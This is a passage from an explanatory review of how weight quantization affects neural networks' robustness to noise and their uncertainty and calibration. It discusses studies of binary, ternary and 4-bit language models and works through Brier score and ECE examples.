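The theorem also states that binary activations increase sensitivity to noise with a standard deviation below 1. For activations drawn from a standard normal distribution, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 flips about 3.2% of the signs, and each flip changes the value by 2. The typical error is √(0.032 × 2²), or about 0.36, so binarization makes the noise about 3.6 times as large. Later layers can average out some of these flips. *Lipschitz Continuity Retained Binary Neural Network* (2022) likewise attributes the weaker robustness of binary networks to error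 amplification.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can DBNNs Robust to Environmental Noise for Resource-constrained Scenarios?*, studied trained binary networks for uses such as classifying bio-electrical signals. They found these networks vulnerable to input noise and traced the weakness to the binary weights and their scaling factors, so the weights that let a network survive coarse rounding can also make it sensitive to noisy inputs. In the image experiments, they altered randomly chosen pixels by 1/255 to 8/255. Penalising the weights and scales during training made the networks more robust than the best earlier method did.

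### Typing errors in prompts

Language models face a different kind of natural noise, such as misspelt words. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (July 2026), Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion weights, quantized to between 2 and 8 bits by six main methods. They later repeated parts of the study with OPT and Qwen3 models.

The questions were altered in fifteen ways. Nine changed characters, for example by swapping two letters ("teh" for "the") or inserting an emoji, and six changed words, for example by adding slang or translating a word into another language. Each method made 4 or 16 changes to a prompt, or fewer if the prompt had too few words.

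Besides accuracy, they measured how well a model's uncertainty separates its wrong answers from its right ones. Uncertainty is the average entropy of the token probabilities, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the 16-bit models on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions.

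| Model | Accuracy, no changes | Accuracy, 4 changes | Accuracy, 16 changes | Ranking, no changes | Ranking, 4 changes | Ranking, 16 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 33.8% | 19.2% | 7.8% | 0.683 | 0.636 | 0.578 |
| 3 billion | 54.9% | 38.4% | 18.9% | 0.722 | 0.689 | 0.608 |
| 8 billion | 69.1% | 51.9% | 28.3% | 0.715 | 0.691 | 0.640 |
| 70 billion | 72.8% | 70.6% | 50.3% | 0.503 | 0.557 | 0.595 |

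Rounding the 8-billion-weight model to 4 bits changed its accuracy on altered questions only slightly. Three of the methods, GPTQ, AWQ and HQQ, improved its ranking score. Across the three model families, 4-bit versions often matched or beat their originals on measures of uncertainty and calibration. At 2 bits, the models behaved very differently from the originals and consistently performed worse.

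Ayadi and colleagues conclude that quantization makes language models more robust to natural changes in their input. The evidence that 4-bit quantization does no harm is stronger than the evidence that it helps. Many of their comparisons hold total memory fixed, so a 4-bit model is compared with a 16-bit model that has a quarter as many weights. Size alone makes models much more robust, since four changes to the input reduced the smallest model's accuracy by 43% and the largest model's by only 3%.

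The improvements in ranking do not have this problem when they compare a model with its own 4-bit version, but they may be small. Each test used 1,000 questions, so a ranking score of about 0.7 has a standard error of nearly 0.02. The 70-billion-weight model is also easy to beat, because its entropy is almost useless for predicting which of its unaltered answers are right. Ayadi and colleagues point out that 4-bit rounding changes the token probabilities very little. This explains why rounding does little harm, but not why it would help.

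These results are compatible with those of Zheng and colleagues. The 4-bit language models had four times as many bits per weight as a binary network, and most of the quantization methods left activations at higher precision. The inputs also differed, since a typing error replaces a few tokens with others that may have appeared in the model's training text, while sensor noise slightly changes many numbers at once.

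### Ranking and calibration

A model can rank its answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose it gives two right answers with 99% and 98% confidence and two wrong ones with 97% and 96%. The ranking score is 1, but the average confidence is 97.5% and only half of the answers are right.

Ayadi and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, which also depends on how informative the predictions are. It sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct ones, which are 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. If a model gives two options 80% and 20%, the score is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 when the first is right and 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 when the second is. A model that always does this is perfectly calibrated if the first option is right 80% of the time, and its average score is 0.32. A model that always gives each option 50% is just as well calibrated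 if each is right half the time, but its score is worse, at 0.50, because its predictions are less informative.

The expected calibration error (ECE) isolates calibration better. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. But it can improve when a network gets worse. *On the Effects of Quantisation on Model Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) describes networks that represent uncertainty about their weights. As coarser rounding raised their error on MNIST, their predictions became less certain and their ECE fell. One type became completely uncertain about every image when its activations had too few bits. Such a network gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10%, and if it is right 10% of the time, its ECE is zero.

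### Uncertainty as the variance of the output

*On the Impact of Weight Quantization on Deep Neural Network Uncertainty* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that quantization greatly increases uncertainty. The study compared full-precision image networks with networks trained to use only the weights −1, 0 and 1. The table shows the results on MNIST.

| Network | Accuracy, full precision | Accuracy, ternary | Increase in uncertainty |
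|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 97.61% | 97.52% | 86-fold |
| LeNet-5 | 99.11% | 99.03% | 159-fold |
| VGG-13 | 99.85% | 99.54% | 32-fold |
| ResNet-18 | 99.63% | 99.38% | 61-fold |

Their measure treats the weights of each layer as independent random draws from one distribution, which they fit to the trained weights. They then calculate how much the output scores would vary between draws. For a unit in the first layer with inputs xᵢ, the variance of the weighted sum is

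v × Σxᵢ²

where v is the variance of the layer's weights. The method carries the variances through the remaining layers and adds up those of the final scores.

Much of the increase may come from the larger size of the ternary weights. Suppose a layer's full-precision weights have a standard deviation of 0.05, so v is 0.0025. If the ternary version has 30% of its weights at −1 and 30% at 1, v is 0.6, or 240 times as large. A shared scaling factor for the ternary weights would shrink this difference, but the ternary networks had none. Drawing the weights independently also discards their arrangement, which contains most of what the network has learned.

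The same problem affects the proposed remedy. Liang and colleagues prove that the uncertainty is zero if the shares p of weights at −1 and q at 1 satisfy

q − p = 0 and p + q − (q − p)² = 0

The only solution is p = q = 0, which means every weight is zero and the network ignores its input. The training method moves towards this condition but keeps the rounding threshold near its usual value to protect accuracy. It reduced the uncertainty of the ternary LeNet-5 by 98.55% and lowered its accuracy from 99.03% to 98.85%.

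This finding is compatible with that of Ayadi and colleagues because the two studies measure different things. Ayadi and colleagues compare a language model's predictions with the correct answers, while Liang and colleagues calculate the spread of scores across hypothetical networks and never compare it with correctness. These two kinds of uncertainty can move in opposite directions. Doubling all the output scores quadruples their variance but makes each prediction more confident. With two classes, doubling the higher score's lead from 2 to 4 raises its probability from 88% to 98%.

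A direct test would measure the ECE of the ternary and full-precision networks on the same images. It should first correct any general over- or underconfidence by dividing all of each network's scores by a single number, chosen on separate examples. Gupta and Ajanthan used the same kind of rescaling to restore gradients. It leaves every answer unchanged, and an engineer can apply it to any quantized model that reports probabilities. It does little to improve a poor ranking of answers by confidence, so the engineer still has to check whether the model's wrong answers are the ones with low confidence.
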